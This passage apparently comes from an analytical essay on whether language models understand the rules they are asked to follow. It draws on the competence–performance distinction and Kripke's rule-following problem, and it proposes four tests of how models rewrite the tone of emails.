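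*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical blog post, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding in people either. It also criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for not giving the tasks to people. This second objection is more serious, because without human scores nobody can tell how large a gap between defining a concept and applying it is normal. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the broader mistake of scoring other systems against an inflated view of human ability.

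The post also says the team inflated the error rates by doubling them. Mancoridis and colleagues did double the rates for recognising examples, because guessing would be right half the time, and the table above gives those rates before doubling. But they did not double the rates for writing and editing. The post halves these too, so its figure of 20% for both should be 40%.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection about definitions and tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correctly classified examples. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This makes it less likely that the choice of keystone caused the result, but a comparison with people is still needed.

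They also asked models to write an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, and then asked separately whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so less often than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. But reasoning didn't reduce inconsistency when models wrote new exam questions, answered them and graded the answers. In that test, o3-mini's grading was wrong by its own standard about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o's.

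ICLWorld provides similar evidence for a current model, using a different test. Before acting, the agents answered a multiple-choice question about the rule they had just seen in a video. In the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of these questions correctly but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. In the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and completed 19.6% of the tasks.

Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than performing a long series of clicks or arm movements, so most of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of carrying out the task, as Liu and colleagues also conclude. With written rules, GPT-6 Astra completed 88.9% of the easy computer tasks, which mostly consist of applying the rule, and 51.4% of the hard ones, where the rule is one part of a long workflow. Rewriting an email is more like the easy tasks.

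A model can also describe a rule correctly without following it. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), two small OpenAI models played a game about where competing businesses should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time but almost never carried it out. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage, but these were not always the same cases. In 14.8% of cases it described the strategy without carrying it out, so in another 14.8% it must have carried it out without describing it. A model can therefore describe a rule better or worse than it follows it.

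Getting the tone right often depends on knowing something about another person. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes identifying someone's mental state from using it to predict what they will do. A model might correctly answer that an email's recipient will feel accused and still leave in the accusing phrase when it rewrites the email.

### Competence and performance

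Psychologists and linguists describe such gaps using a standard distinction between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

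Poor performance may have causes other than a lack of competence, and researchers can test for this by removing those causes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they can't control their hands well. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence.

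Several of the failures described earlier look more like the babies' than like Nim's. For example, Qwen2.5-7B could explain vaccines at length without using "the" if it wrote an ordinary answer first. Other researchers have found similar gaps between what a model can do and what it does when asked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the linguistic knowledge evident in models' probabilities with their answers to direct questions. For the languages with the most training data, the smallest Gemma 3 base model's probabilities were 47 percentage points more accurate than its answers, while the gap for the largest model was 7 points. Models, especially small ones, may therefore have knowledge that they can't express when asked.

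This reasoning is easy to take too far. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations ranked hazardous medical cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures measure different things, though the paper describes the difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. A model could rank cases well and still require too much evidence before flagging a hazard. A probe can also find information the model can't use. The evidence for a hidden ability is much stronger when changing the task reveals the ability, as it did for the babies.

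Firestone also notes the opposite problem, that a person and a machine can perform equally well for different reasons. A model that adds "I hope you're well" to every email would pass many tests of friendliness but fail with the passive-aggressive email about the figures, where extra pleasantries make things worse. In Vasileva's test, sentence lengths had to read the same in both directions. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned carefully about the rule and failed, while Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its sentences, so a reader who saw only the scores would credit the wrong model with understanding the rule.

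### Which rule is the model following?

Even perfect performance leaves what philosophers call the rule-following problem. It comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and its best-known version is Saul Kripke's (1982). *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models.

Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may have always meant another function, "quus":

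x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits "quus" as well as "plus", so nothing in your record shows that you meant "plus" and should now answer 125 instead of 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but questions what makes it true that you were following one rule and not the other.

One response is that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. But the sceptic can question whether that disposition also fits some other rule, which differs only for numbers you will never reach. Kripke's own answer is that a community fixes the rule by continuing to correct people who depart from it. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark provides no such ongoing correction and only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments. Users and human raters do correct chat models, though a correction in one conversation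 may never affect the next.

The same problem arises with "be concise". Suppose a model has turned a thousand rambling emails into good short ones. Its record could fit any of these rules, which give different results for other texts:

| Rule | A note with nothing to spare | A 300-word lease summary in which everything matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cut what the reader doesn't need | Stays the same | Stays the same |
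| Cut at least a third | Loses something needed | Loses something needed |
| Stay under 100 words | Stays the same | Loses something needed |

No finite set of good answers proves that a model has learned what people mean by "concise", and good answers on a test set of only rambling emails are especially weak evidence. Testers can get stronger evidence by including texts for which the rules a model could plausibly have learned give different results. This won't rule out every alternative, since a model might follow the right rule except in letters about beekeeping, but it can rule out the plausible ones.

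The argument doesn't show that models fail to follow the ordinary rule. It applies equally to people, and nobody concludes from it that people can't add or be concise. It also fits addition better than style, because 68 + 57 has one right answer, while careful editors would shorten the same email differently without any of them necessarily being wrong. So a model whose version differs from one editor's hasn't necessarily followed a different rule.

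Barman and colleagues also ran experiments in which the rule was known. In one, they gave models a procedure for adding numbers one digit at a time and asked for every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%. The researchers take such declines as evidence that the models had not mastered the rule.

The distinction between competence and performance suggests a check. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps as a five-digit one. If a model followed the right rule and had the same small chance of a slip at each step, its accuracy should fall to

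(accuracy on five-digit sums)⁷

For Qwen3-32B, that is 0.90⁷, or 48%, not far above its actual 39%. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 0.82⁷, or 25%, but its actual score was 0%. Occasional slips could therefore account for most of Qwen's decline, but Llama's failure had some other cause.

Even Qwen's correct answers are doubtful evidence that it was using the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps, so it probably found the other 66 totals another way. Similarly, a model may make an email friendly as asked even if it wrongly explains what it changed.

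### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests that could distinguish a model that responds to tone and content from one that reproduces typical rewrites. These are the results that each view predicts:

| Test | If the model grasps tone and content | If it reproduces typical rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new constraints | An unfamiliar tone is about as easy as a familiar one of equal difficulty | An unfamiliar tone comes out as the nearest common one |
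| Selective change | Only the requested quality changes | Qualities that usually change together still do |
| Free combination | Rare combinations work about as well as common ones | Rare combinations drift towards common ones |
| Stability under rewording | Different wordings of a request have the same effect, and a small change in meaning changes the result | The result depends on how familiar the wording is |

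Researchers could test transfer by borrowing the method of Zimmerman and colleagues and describing an invented tone without giving examples. For example, they could ask a model to write as if every request were a favour to a rival whom the sender secretly admires. People would have to try the task first, because researchers could learn nothing about models from a tone that no person can write in. If the model is open, researchers could also search its training data to check that the tone is rare.

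Testing for selective change requires texts in which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong result, such as the email whose thanks were sarcastic. Judges would check separately whether the sarcasm was gone and whether each part of the complaint remained. The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. A model that understands the request may still make occasional mistakes, but they should vary. If it adds apologies whenever it removes hostility, it has probably learned to make the two changes together. The instruction should also specify that everything else must stay the same, so that a model doesn't fail just because it took the request as an invitation to improve the email.

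To test whether a model can combine qualities freely, researchers would compare its performance on rare pairs, such as "formal but affectionate" or "blunt but not hostile", with its performance on common ones, such as "formal but polite". Some pairs are rare partly because they are hard to write, and researchers could identify these by scoring human writers on the same pairs. The model must also be able to produce each quality alone, since one that can't write affectionately will fail at "formal but affectionate" however well it combines qualities.

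Rewording is the easiest of the four tests to misread, because a model that ignored instructions entirely would respond identically to every wording and look stable, much like the models that learned equally well from good and misleading prompts. Researchers therefore need two kinds of variant. One kind keeps the meaning but shares few words with the original request. For example, "Take the sting out but keep the complaint" should have the same effect as the original. The other kind keeps most of the words but asks for something different, so "Make this less passive-aggressive and drop the complaint" should give a very different email.
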